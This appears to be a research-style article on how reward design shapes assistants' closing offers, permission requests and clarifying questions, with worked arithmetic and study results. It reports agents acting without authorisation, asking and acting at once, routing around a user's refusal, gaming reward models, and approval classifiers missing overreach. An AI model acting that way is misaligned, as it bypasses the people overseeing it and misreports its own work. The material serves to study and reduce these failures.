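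It is unclear why ChatGPT began ending replies this way. OpenAI shipped its February and May style updates in both ChatGPT and the API, which outside developers use with their own prompts. This suggests that the model itself changed, but neither update was about closing offers. The most informative test would count offers in one model at each stage of training, with and without the system prompt, and only the developer can run it.

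### Judging the offer by what follows

If the problem is that raters see only one reply, one remedy is to let the conversation continue before scoring it. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this for clarifying questions by simulating one more exchange. Under the same method, a closing offer would earn credit only if the simulated user accepted it and the extra work was useful. Zhang, Knox and Choi didn't measure how replies ended, so the effect on closing offers is untested.

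Adding turns isn't enough by itself to prevent these problems. In a second experiment, Baldo and colleagues let the counselling policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model could see the policy's earlier replies, so it could in principle have marked down repetition. The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and stacked questions and menus of options appeared again. The reward was the average of the reward model's scores for each reply, so it didn't depend on whether a question had helped. Zhang, Knox and Choi instead based the preference on how the conversation turned out, which is probably the important difference.

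Correcting the reward model didn't work either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons in which a good reply without the listed habits beat one that had them. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set (78.6% against 78.5%), and a policy trained on it picked up mostly different habits.

Scoring future turns may also be too weak to undo an existing habit. Suppose users accept 3% of offers, with the values given at the start of the section. An average offer is then worth 0.006 minus 0.01, or −0.004. If a model that makes offers in 96% of its replies trains on that reward with β = 0.05, the rate falls only to about 95.6%. Scoring the outcome removes the incentive to make more offers, but a model that already makes them may also need a penalty like the ones in Dynalize. Simulated users would have to decline offers as often as real people do, since users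 who always accepted would make every offer look worthwhile.

### The same offer for every request

A useful offer depends on the request. An assistant that offers because offers score well makes them at much the same rate everywhere. To check, a developer can prepare requests of three types:

- requests that need nothing more, such as a unit conversion or a message of thanks
- requests with a natural next step, such as a draft letter that the user may want to adapt
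- requests that explicitly ask for the answer and nothing else

If 10% of replies to the first type end in an offer and 50% of replies to the second do, the assistant is choosing when to make one. If both rates climb towards 90% over successive checkpoints, training is reinforcing closing offers in general. Offers on the third type are the clearest sign of this, because the user has already declined them.

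The developer can look for the cause before training by deleting the final offer from a set of replies and rescoring them with the reward model. If removing the offer lowers the score about as much for a unit conversion as for a draft letter, the reward model is rewarding the offer regardless of the request, and the policy will probably learn to add it. The same test works for farewells and teasers.

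The other half of the signature is that users rarely accept the offers. None of the experiments above measured acceptance, but a developer with conversation logs could. The acceptance rate alone overstates an offer's value, because some users would have asked for the extra work anyway. A fairer test removes the offer from a random share of replies and compares how often users request the same work with and without it. If 4% accept when the assistant offers and 3% ask when it doesn't, the offer helps one user in a hundred, and the other 99 read it without benefit.

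## Permission requests that have become routine

Unlike a closing offer, a permission request stops the work until someone replies. The pause is worthwhile before an agent deletes a customer database. If the agent asks before opening each of forty files, the requests use up the user's attention and protect very little.

Some requests come from the software that runs the agent. Under the earlier default settings described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent needed approval for every file write and shell command. The software showed the prompt even when a command was safe, so training the model couldn't change the rule. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six coding tools in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Three asked before their built-in tools changed a project file, and the other three made the change without asking. The same model could therefore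 produce many prompts in one coding tool and few in another.

Some permission requests come from the software that runs the agent, and others come from the model, which writes "Shall I go ahead?" and stops. Only the model's requests can result from rewards for asking, though a line in the agent's instructions can also cause them. To separate the two kinds, a developer can run the agent on an isolated copy of the project with the software's prompts switched off, so that any remaining requests come from the model.

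### What a request is worth

Let d be the chance that the person refuses, h the harm that a refusal avoids, and k the burden of reading and answering. The gain from asking, which was p1 − p0 for a question, is now d × h, so

value of the request = d × h − k

As before, a completed task is worth 1. Suppose people refuse 2% of requests and each request has a burden of 0.05. If a refused action would have done a harm of 1, about as bad as losing one task's work, each request is worth 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03. If the harm is 10, it is worth 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15. Asking breaks even at a harm of 2.5. So one request can be worth making while another with the same wording and chance of refusal is not, because the action it asks about is harder to undo.

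The chance of refusal, d, also depends on how many unwanted actions the user catches. Suppose the user wouldn't want 2% of an agent's actions. Then d is 0.02 only if the user catches all of them. If the user catches a quarter, d falls to 0.005, and the request with a harm of 10 has a net value of zero.

### How training can teach an agent to ask at every step

Developers have good reason to penalise an agent heavily for acting without approval. But if the penalty for asking is tiny, the agent can avoid the heavy one by asking all the time. The table compares two rewards that both subtract 0.01 for each request. One also subtracts 1 for an unapproved change that the user would have refused, and the other subtracts 1 for any unapproved change. In every row, the user would refuse 2% of the time.

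| Action | Harm | Value of the request | Gain from asking: penalty if the user would have refused | Gain from asking: penalty for any unapproved change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that version control can restore | 0.1 | −0.048 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Restart a shared server | 1 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Delete records that have no backup | 10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Both rewards favour asking by the same amount in every row because neither accounts for the harm. A reward that subtracted the actual harm and 0.05 per request would match the value column exactly.

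GRPO's normalization removes the size of the penalty, as it did with ask costs. In a group of four rollouts where two ask and everything else goes equally well, asking scores −1 if the user would have agreed, because of the 0.01 cost, and +1 if the user would have refused. The average score for asking is 2d − 1, or −0.96 when d is 0.02. Training then discourages the request even where the harm is 10, and raising the penalty makes no difference.

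Removing the penalty of 0.01 for asking reverses the result. Groups in which the user would have agreed are then tied, so the agent learns only from groups with a refusal, all of which favour asking. A developer could also make training favour asking by filling the training set with dangerous situations. If users would refuse in 60% of them, asking scores +0.2 on average, and an agent that can't tell these situations from safe ones learns to ask in both. Research on permission requests consists mostly of user surveys, incident collections and tests of reviewers, so these are still predictions from the arithmetic.

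Agents can also ask for permission and act in the same message. Suppose a finished task earns a reward of 1, an unfinished one earns 0, and an agent that waits for a reply runs out of steps 10% of the time. Waiting then earns 0.9 on average. If the grader checks only that a request comes before the change, an agent that asks and acts at once earns 1. The user still has to read the request, but a refusal comes too late to prevent the change.

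In an article published by O'Reilly, a developer describes this behaviour in an agent that managed releases of his open-source tool. He had told it to fix every outstanding problem in the current release. It replied that it would put off two of them unless he wanted them fixed now, and in the same response it recorded both as deferred. He banned closings of the form "want me to X", but replaced the ban within a day because he expected the agent to find other wording. His new rule instead described how a reply should end, with the work finished and nothing waiting for a signal. The old pattern hadn't returned when he wrote the article. This is one person's account of one set of tools, and it doesn't show that reward caused the habit.

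### What happens to the people who are asked

In 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks risky actions. Users were accepting 93% of permission prompts at that time, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans, they were accepting 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

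A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were for safe actions, or that people had stopped reading them. Users were still willing to disagree when they had something to judge, since they rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. If each rejection avoids a harm of only 1, and reviewing a plan has a burden of 0.2, four times that of a command, then the average net value of showing a plan is 0.39 − 0.2 = 0.19. For a command that people reject 3% of the time, the net value of asking is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02.

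To test whether people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been careless because they weren't working on their own code, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had a product to promote.

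At these rates, if 2% of actions are unwanted and each does harm of 10, an early request is worth −0.016 and a late one −0.04. Someone who clicks without reading spends less effort, so the burden may fall. If it falls to 0.01, the early request is worth 0.024 and the late one is worth 0.

Routine requests also make later ones less protective. If a dangerous action with a harm of 10 is certain to come up late in the session, and the fifty prompts before it reduce the chance of catching it from 17% to 5%, expected harm rises by 1.2. Spread over those prompts, that adds 0.024 to the burden of each, raising it by about half from the 0.05 assumed at the start.

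Surveys give a more flattering picture, because people describe their own habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skimmed them.
- 20.6% approved by default.
- 33.6% had become less careful over time.
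- 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely.

Most respondents try to match their attention to the stakes, which is harder when the prompts look the same for every action. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and he couldn't tell whether it respected his refusals.

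Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still often approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, from running destructive commands to reading secrets, and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference too small to count as evidence that the two groups differ.

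Even among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who inspected the changes line by line were more careful with four of the seven kinds of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

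Zhong and colleagues studied what happens when users with these habits face a bad command. They analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, including confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and flaws that hadn't yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports, and some had both of the following problems. In 80, the user had switched to a mode that approves everything. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often prompts prevent harm, but it does show that people respond to too many requests by turning them all off, including the few worth reading.

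### When approvals become training data

Approvals given out of fatigue can also make the agent's requests worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training will favour whatever is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. It is a position paper and reports no experiment.

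Suppose an agent earns 1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. If it asks to "delete the customer_old table, which has no backup" and users refuse half the time, it earns 0 on average. If it asks to "tidy up the database" and users refuse 5% of the time, it earns 0.9. The vaguer request also shifts responsibility to the user more easily, as with the approvals discussed under safe credit.

The problem also affects tools that learn a user's preferences from past decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that users may repeatedly approve an action because they are tired or facing a deadline, and that a tool shouldn't take this to mean they want to allow the same action in future.

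### The case for asking often

Agents do take actions that nobody authorised, and Anthropic keeps an internal log of these cases. One agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches from a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another tried to alter a production database. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In August, Anthropic described a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, until the classifier stopped it.

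The strongest argument for asking at every step is that the agent may be wrong about the stakes. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy sees no reason to ask before wiping it. A rule that depends on the agent's judgement fails in these cases, but a fixed prompt still appears. The harm can also be very large. Of the file-damage reports where the outcome was known, 40% involved data that couldn't be fully recovered. With a harm of 1,000, asking is worthwhile even if the person refuses only one request in ten thousand.

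That argument assumes the person reads the request. Someone who caught problems at the 5% rate testers showed late in their sessions would usually approve a fixed prompt shown before the database was wiped. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and this rate didn't change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed.

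The classifier did less well in an earlier evaluation on real cases, where it let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for permission. Some of the 52 cases were in the set because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch some of these actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

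This suggests sending people fewer requests but not eliminating them. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and by then the user has a specific reason to look.

Another way to reduce permission requests is to make more actions reversible, so that mistakes do less harm. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still awaiting the user's decision. The file system can't undo the leak of a password, so it asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

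### What developers' specifications ask for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists ways to limit the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). These include controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. When an agent asks to run an opaque script, the user has to decide without that information.

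OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that models should follow a chain of command, which includes the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A user or developer should therefore usually be able to tell an agent which actions need permission. None of the measures listed for limiting errors requires an agent to ask permission before every step, and an agent that asks and proceeds isn't controlling its side effects. Outsiders can't easily check how well the models comply, because OpenAI's published tests of adherence cover only text conversations and the company measures agent behaviour internally.

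Anthropic's published rules for auto mode let the agent read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to a classifier unless the user has set a narrow rule allowing them. The classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion. But when the classifier blocks an action, the agent should look for a safer way to continue before it stops to ask.

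In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers who use agents, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

### Requests that ignore the stakes

An agent that weighs its requests asks more often as the possible harm grows and less often when the user can easily undo the action. An agent that asks by habit does so at much the same rate throughout. To tell them apart, a developer can keep the command the same and change only its consequences:

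- deleting a folder that has a backup, or the same folder with no backup
- changing a test database, or a production database with the same structure
- sending a file to a colleague, or to an outside address

Because the command is nearly the same in the reversible and irreversible cases, the agent can't pass the test by reacting to words such as "delete". Suppose that early in training it requests permission for 10% of the reversible actions and 85% of the irreversible ones. If those rates later reach 80% and 95%, the agent has nearly stopped distinguishing between the two. A developer who tracked only the irreversible actions would see the rate rise from 85% to 95% and take it for an improvement.

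On the same tasks, the developer should record whether the agent waited for an answer. If the agent asks and acts in the same message, that counts as acting without approval, however the request is worded. The developer should also refuse some requests and check whether the agent then reaches the same result by another route, which would show that the request was a formality.

Approval rates are harder to interpret, since a rate of 97% could come from a cautious agent with an attentive user or from an agent that asks out of routine and a tired user. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers, and checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. If reviewers catch the planted errors but approve nearly everything else, the agent is mostly asking about safe actions, and the reward for asking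 needs changing. If they miss the planted errors, their approvals are little evidence of how well the agent behaves, and developers shouldn't use them to train it.

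## The simulated user that answers questions in training

In training, the simulated user's replies determine p1, the chance of success after asking, so they affect the reward for a question as much as a bonus or a penalty does. The earlier question about a date format, for example, had a gain of 0.08, enough to justify a burden of k = 0.05, assuming the user always answers. If real users give a usable answer only half the time, the gain is 0.04 and the question isn't worth asking. An agent trained with a simulated user who always answers will still ask it.

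### What a perfect respondent teaches

A simulated user is usually given the whole goal and replies to every question, no matter how many the agent asks. It may also reveal more than the agent asked for.

A simulated user that knows everything and always replies encourages over-asking, as with the date format. Simulated users can also inflate test results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It attributes this to simulators volunteering the relevant facts at the start, continuing to cooperate when the agent makes errors, and never showing real frustration. Volunteering facts at the start raises p0, which discourages asking. An agent trained this way gets little practice at noticing missing information, so it may guess when a real user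 leaves something out.

An agent trained with a simulated user who can't leave doesn't learn that extra questions can drive people away. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success and one more question would raise it to 83%. If one real user in twenty gives up when asked, the question lowers the chance of success to 0.95 × 0.83, or 79%. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes, found that when a particular person's willingness declines, the simulated version of that person doesn't show it. Making every simulated user a little less agreeable wouldn't fix this, because the agent has to learn which users are losing patience.

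Training with a simulated user that volunteers details favours vague questions. Suppose a request has four missing details, the agent guesses each correctly 80% of the time, and it receives a reward of 1 for success minus 0.05 per question. If the simulated user answers "Could you tell me more?" with all four details, the agent receives 0.95, compared with 0.80 for asking four specific questions. A real user might give one detail in reply, and an agent that then guesses the other three succeeds only 51% of the time.

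An assistant's score can depend on how forthcoming the user is, even when the task stays the same. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 chat assistants the same medical cases with different simulated patients. All 20 covered more of what a consultation should cover when the patient was informed and receptive than when the patient was private and short of time. The average gap was 7 points out of 100, and the informed, receptive patients volunteered much of the extra history.

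A simulated user can also be too strict about wording. If the simulator answers "Which year?" 95% of the time but "What period should this cover?" only 60% of the time, and an answer adds 0.4 to the reward, the first wording yields 0.14 more reward on average, even though a person would treat the two questions alike. The agent may also learn to rephrase a rejected question until the simulator answers it, which to a real user would feel like being asked the same thing repeatedly.

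### Three ways to build the respondent

| Design | Reply to a broad question | Reply to a good question in unexpected words | What follows a wrong guess | Habit it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form model that knows the whole goal | Often several details at once | Usually an answer | The task fails | Over-asking and vague openers |
| Judge that returns a stored answer or "irrelevant question" | Usually a rejection | Sometimes a rejection | The task fails | Guessing the expected wording |
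| User who can accept or correct the agent's answer | Depends on the user's instructions | Usually an answer | A correction and another attempt | Guessing first, where mistakes are cheap |

The free-form model is the most natural to talk to and the hardest to keep from revealing the goal. The stored-answer judge, which HiL-Bench uses, lets a developer count hits and misses exactly. Developers can combine the two by letting the simulator answer in its own words but limiting it to one fact at a time. Only the third design lets the agent answer right away and leave the user to object, as it can in most real conversations.

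### Asking first or accepting a correction

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tests that choice. Its method, REVOIR, needs no training, because a language model estimates the value of asking at every turn. In the paper's question-answering experiments it works as follows:

1. The model lists five possible meanings of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores become weights that sum to 1.
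2. It writes five candidate questions and simulates the user's reply to each one under each meaning.
3. After each simulated reply, it updates the weights, drafts an answer and scores that answer against the meanings.
4. It subtracts the cost of the messages, then asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now.

If the user can correct an answer, the value of answering now also includes the value of a second attempt. REVOIR multiplies the second attempt's value by the chance of a correction, which it sets at 1 minus the largest weight.

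For example, suppose two meanings have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a right answer is worth 1, and either a question or a correction would settle the meaning but reduce that value by 0.05. If the answer ends the conversation, answering now is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.95. If the user can correct the answer, answering now is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98, because the 0.05 is lost only when the guess is wrong. If a wrong answer also does harm before the user can correct it, asking is better once that harm exceeds 0.075. A wrong answer to a trivia question does much less harm than that, and deleting a database by mistake does much more.

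The main test used a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user, and a language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant:

| Method | Answer ends the conversation: questions / score | User can correct: questions / corrections / score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 / 0.495 | 0 / 0 / 0.495 |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 3.80 / 0.541 | 4.45 / 0.64 / 0.568 |
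| Asks until it is certain enough | 3.86 / 0.522 | 9.91 / 1.95 / 0.541 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.28 / 0.451 | 4.14 / 0.83 / 0.493 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 / 0.537 | 1.00 / 1.25 / 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 / 0.553 | 2.58 / 1.27 / 0.562 |

REVOIR was the only method that asked fewer questions when the user could correct it. Its total of questions and corrections also fell at all but the smallest of the seven word budgets. The advantage in correctness was slight with this model and clearer with Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini.

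The questions improved the score only slightly. At the smallest budget, 1.94 questions raised it by 0.042, or about 0.02 each, which would not offset a burden of 0.05. REVOIR asked them because its cost function assigns no penalty to messages within the word budget.

In a second test, on household cooking tasks where the user's preferences were hidden, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them when it had examples of other users. A policy fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The gap is much larger than in the trivia test, perhaps because the user's preferences matter more in cooking.

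To check the simulated user, the paper had people from a university read logged conversations along with what the user had really meant, and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulator's in 72 of 89 conversations:

| | Simulator accepted | Simulator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 64 | 10 |
| People rejected | 7 | 8 |

The simulator and people agreed 81% of the time overall, but people backed only 8 of the simulator's 18 rejections. The paper attributes six of the disputed rejections to answers that read well but conflicted with the intended meaning, so the simulator was sometimes right to object. However, the paper's breakdown of these rejections adds up to eleven instead of ten. The simulator also accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected. If a developer trained an agent with this simulated user, needless rejections would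 make answering first look more burdensome than it is, and wrongly accepted answers would reward guessing. The sample is small, the annotators were playing the role of someone else, and they didn't judge the simulator's replies to clarifying questions, which matter most for an agent that learns to ask.

In the last test, the simulated user was inattentive. At each turn there was a 20% chance of a reply such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's own model of the user didn't allow for. When an answer ended the conversation, REVOIR still had the highest scores with both Llama models. When the user could correct the answer, the 8B version came within 0.004 of a variant that maximises information, with about half as many questions. REVOIR also held up as the share of dismissive replies rose from 30% to 90%, while the prompted agents got worse. However, the score ignores the length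 and burden of the conversation, so it doesn't show that the questions were still worth asking when 90% of replies gave no information. No policy trained with an inattentive user, so the test gives little evidence about what a policy would learn from one.

### When the reward requires a choice

A simulated user can also have needs that the reward doesn't count. In the travel tasks from Deng and colleagues, an assistant helps a traveller with two parts of a trip, such as a flight and a hotel, and records one final choice for each. The best option earns 1, another acceptable option 0.8, and a wrong or missing choice 0. Separately, a model judges whether the assistant met the traveller's expressed needs, such as plain language or a comparison of prices.

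Across 19 models, the two scores had a rank correlation of −0.63, so the models that earned the most for choosing tended to do worst on needs. Choice quality explains little of this, because every model earned between 84% and 96% of the available credit on the choices it recorded. The models differed mainly in how often they recorded a choice, which ranged from 41% to 93% of the time.

One need accounts for most of the negative correlation. A traveller called the "concise decider" wanted a brief reason and a chance to respond before any irrevocable choice. Without that need, the correlation weakens to −0.27, whereas removing any other need leaves it between −0.60 and −0.73. The concise decider's conversations show the conflict directly:

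| | Assistant waited for a response | Assistant didn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 576 | 303 |
| No choice recorded | 32% | 0% |
| Average reward | 50.2 | 69.1 |
| Average reward when both choices were recorded | 95.2 | 90.9 |

Waiting lowered the reward because conversations sometimes ended before the assistant had made a choice, not because its choices were worse. Deng and colleagues trained no models, but training an agent on this reward would probably teach it to book before the traveller could object. The reward does discourage the most reckless bookings. When an assistant recorded a choice in its first reply, before hearing any preferences, 36% of those choices were wrong, compared with 2% of later ones.

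Deng and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and give several reasons for caution:

- The protocol made every recorded choice irreversible, which builds the conflict in, and the assistants' instructions didn't say that a missing choice earned nothing.
- With only 19 models, the effect of removing the one need is itself uncertain.
- Each model ran once per task and condition, and GPT-6 Luna played the traveller and judged the needs of every model, including itself.
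- The needs score reflects a model's judgment and not the satisfaction of real travellers.

The result also depends on which model plays the traveller. One persona voiced 8.6% of its needs when GPT-6 Luna played it and 67.1% when GPT-5.6 Sol did. The 67.1% figure comes from a single run with a different assistant, so the choice of simulator may not explain the whole difference.

### Testing with a second simulator

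A developer can check during training whether an agent's habits depend on its respondent. At each checkpoint, the agent attempts the same held-out tasks with the training simulator and with a second one that it never trains on. The second simulator should differ in one way at a time:

| Second simulator | Healthy response | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Terse: answers only the exact question | A few more questions, each narrower, with similar success | One broad question followed by guesses |
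| Slow: each reply uses up several of the agent's steps | Fewer later questions, and related ones grouped together | The same number of questions, and unfinished tasks |
| Unreliable: one reply in five is wrong or dismissive | Checks doubtful replies, and states an assumption if the user doesn't know | Repeats the question or acts on a false reply |

The agent should ask a first question equally often with both users, because it has seen nothing yet that distinguishes them. The developer should therefore compare what happens after the first reply. To test the first question too, the developer can describe the user in the agent's instructions, for example as someone who replies once an hour.

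In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) show why testing needs a second simulator, because one alone can hide differences between assistants. They trained copies of one chat assistant with GRPO and varied only the simulated user, which was either a model told to play a user or the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. When tested with the role-playing simulator, the two assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the role-playing one scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5.

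If an agent does badly with a harder user, training it with that user may not help. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 40% of a simulated customer's sentences with "[inaudible]". The customer didn't know which sentences the agent had missed. On retail tasks, the success rate of an agent trained with the clear user dropped from 53.9% to 41.2% when it faced the garbled one. Agents trained with GRPO on the garbled user did no better with that user, beyond the variation between runs, and several did worse with a clear one.

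Asking more questions didn't help either. On booking tasks, a prompt that made the agent ask five times as often after a garbled reply raised an untrained agent's success by 1.9 points and lowered a trained agent's by 1.2. In conversations where a necessary detail seemed to have gone missing, a single request to repeat it at the right moment recovered 41% of the loss, or 25% in the cases that passed an audit. Asking after every garbled reply recovered 12%. A bonus for questions that repaired a gap made no difference, since it changed the reward signal in only 2–7% of rollout groups. Bao and colleagues got better results by giving credit to individual turns, comparing turns from different rollouts in which the agent had recorded the same situation. This raised a small model's success on the booking tasks with garbled replies from 72.0% to 76.8%.

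A second simulator can mislead as well. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests trained agents with simulated users built on several frontier models. One of these models, Claude Opus 5, refused to play the user in a persuasion task, so the resulting scores of zero did not measure the agents' performance. Results can also vary between runs. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, three runs of one setup were up to 6.1 points apart, so developers should compare results task by task and repeat the runs. The gap between simulators can even reverse. Agents trained with a smaller simulator and agents trained with a larger one each did better with their own simulator after four passes through the training tasks, but this was no longer true after eight.

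### What only trials with people can settle

A simulator can't show how large the burden k really is, how often people know the answer, when they give up, or whether they would rather correct a mistake than prevent it. A developer can build assumptions about these into the simulator, but the agent then learns those assumptions.

In the closest trial with real users, Suh and colleagues had 283 people work on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and choose between their replies. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 51% of comparisons against the untrained one, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. The warning from the fine-tuned simulator was therefore correct. But the trial measured which replies people preferred, not how many questions the assistants asked, and the training reward was a general quality score with no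 term for asking.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) counted how often existing agents asked questions. They asked something in 56.3% of their turns with people and 51.8% with simulated users. The simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, about twice the rate for people (9.8%). These differences are modest, and they don't show how an agent behaves after a reward has changed its question-asking.

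To test how the ask reward or the simulator affects an agent's questions to real users, a developer would train two versions of the agent that differ only in that one part and assign users to them at random. Some requests should be complete, and others should lack a detail that the user knows. The developer would record how many questions the agent asked, what share of them users answered, how much time users spent, how many users gave up and whether the task succeeded. Detecting a difference between 40% and 50% success would take just under 400 conversations per version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

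## Counterfactual tests of a question's worth

Even when an agent asks a question, gets a reply and completes the task, it gained nothing by asking if it would have completed the task anyway. To measure a question's worth, a developer must compare what happened with what would have happened without the question or its answer. A *reply-removal test* deletes the user's reply from the conversation and checks how much harder it becomes to predict the right answer. An *ask-or-proceed test* goes back to the moment before the question, lets the agent continue without asking, and compares the results. Developers can run both tests at checkpoints during training, and some have built them into the training itself.

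### Information and value

Both tests draw on Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), which separated how much a fact reveals from how much a decision-maker gains by knowing it. Huang and colleagues, who developed the CLEAT training method, illustrate the difference with a small example. An agent must guess a hidden yes-or-no fact and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. The user also has a preference among K equally likely options, which has no bearing on the guess. Asking about the preference yields log K of information and asking about the fact yields log 2, or about 10 bits and 1 bit when there are 1,000 options. But only knowing the fact raises the agent's expected reward, from one half to one. A reward for information would therefore be about ten times as large for the useless question.

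The classical theory also assumes a decision-maker who makes the best use of every answer. Free information can't hurt such a person, who can always ignore it, but an agent in training can ignore a useful reply or misuse it. Huang and colleagues extend their example to two agents that both guess "no" when they don't ask. One follows the reply and earns 1, while the other ignores it and still earns 0.5 on average. The question is worth 0.5 to the first agent and nothing to the second, so a test has to use the agent whose questions are being judged.

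An agent can also estimate the value of a question without any test. Dong and colleagues have the model imagine replies and apply the formula for a question's value to them. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost, but it relies on the model's own probabilities. Huang and colleagues adapted the idea for a 4-billion-parameter model, which asked when it predicted that doing so would raise its chance of success by enough. Its score rose from 26.7 to 49.2 on travel planning but fell from 49.1 to 39.0 on a version of twenty questions.

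### Removing the reply

The training method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, called CIGAsk, scores each question by what the reply adds:

gain from the reply = log P(right answer, given the conversation) − log P(right answer, given the conversation without the reply)

The probabilities come from a reference model that is frozen throughout training. Both versions of the conversation include the agent's question, and one leaves out only the reply. If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3 and credits the agent with 0.42 for the question.

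In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for the operating loss carryforward from a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019, but didn't name a year. A prompted model asked for "more context", the user restated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. The vague question would have received almost no reward, because the restated request brings the reference model no closer to the answer. The method requires only the right answer, which the outcome reward already requires, and doesn't need a list of missing details.

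The choice of reference model strongly affects the results. The paper measures answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words an answer shares with the correct one. With a frozen reference, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.795 on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents, and asked about 87% of ambiguous queries. When the model in training scored its own questions, it reached 0.607 and asked about only 23%. A model that scores itself can raise the gain by getting worse at predicting the answer without the reply. If the probability of the answer without the reply falls from 0.2 to 0.05 while the probability with the reply stays at 0.8, the gain doubles from 1.39 to 2.77, although the question is no better.

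Self-scoring doesn't always fail. *InfoPO* and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* also use the model being trained to score replies. The second paper trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents, with a simulated user that revealed facts only in reply to specific questions. Average success rose from 15.4% with no questions to 17.8%.

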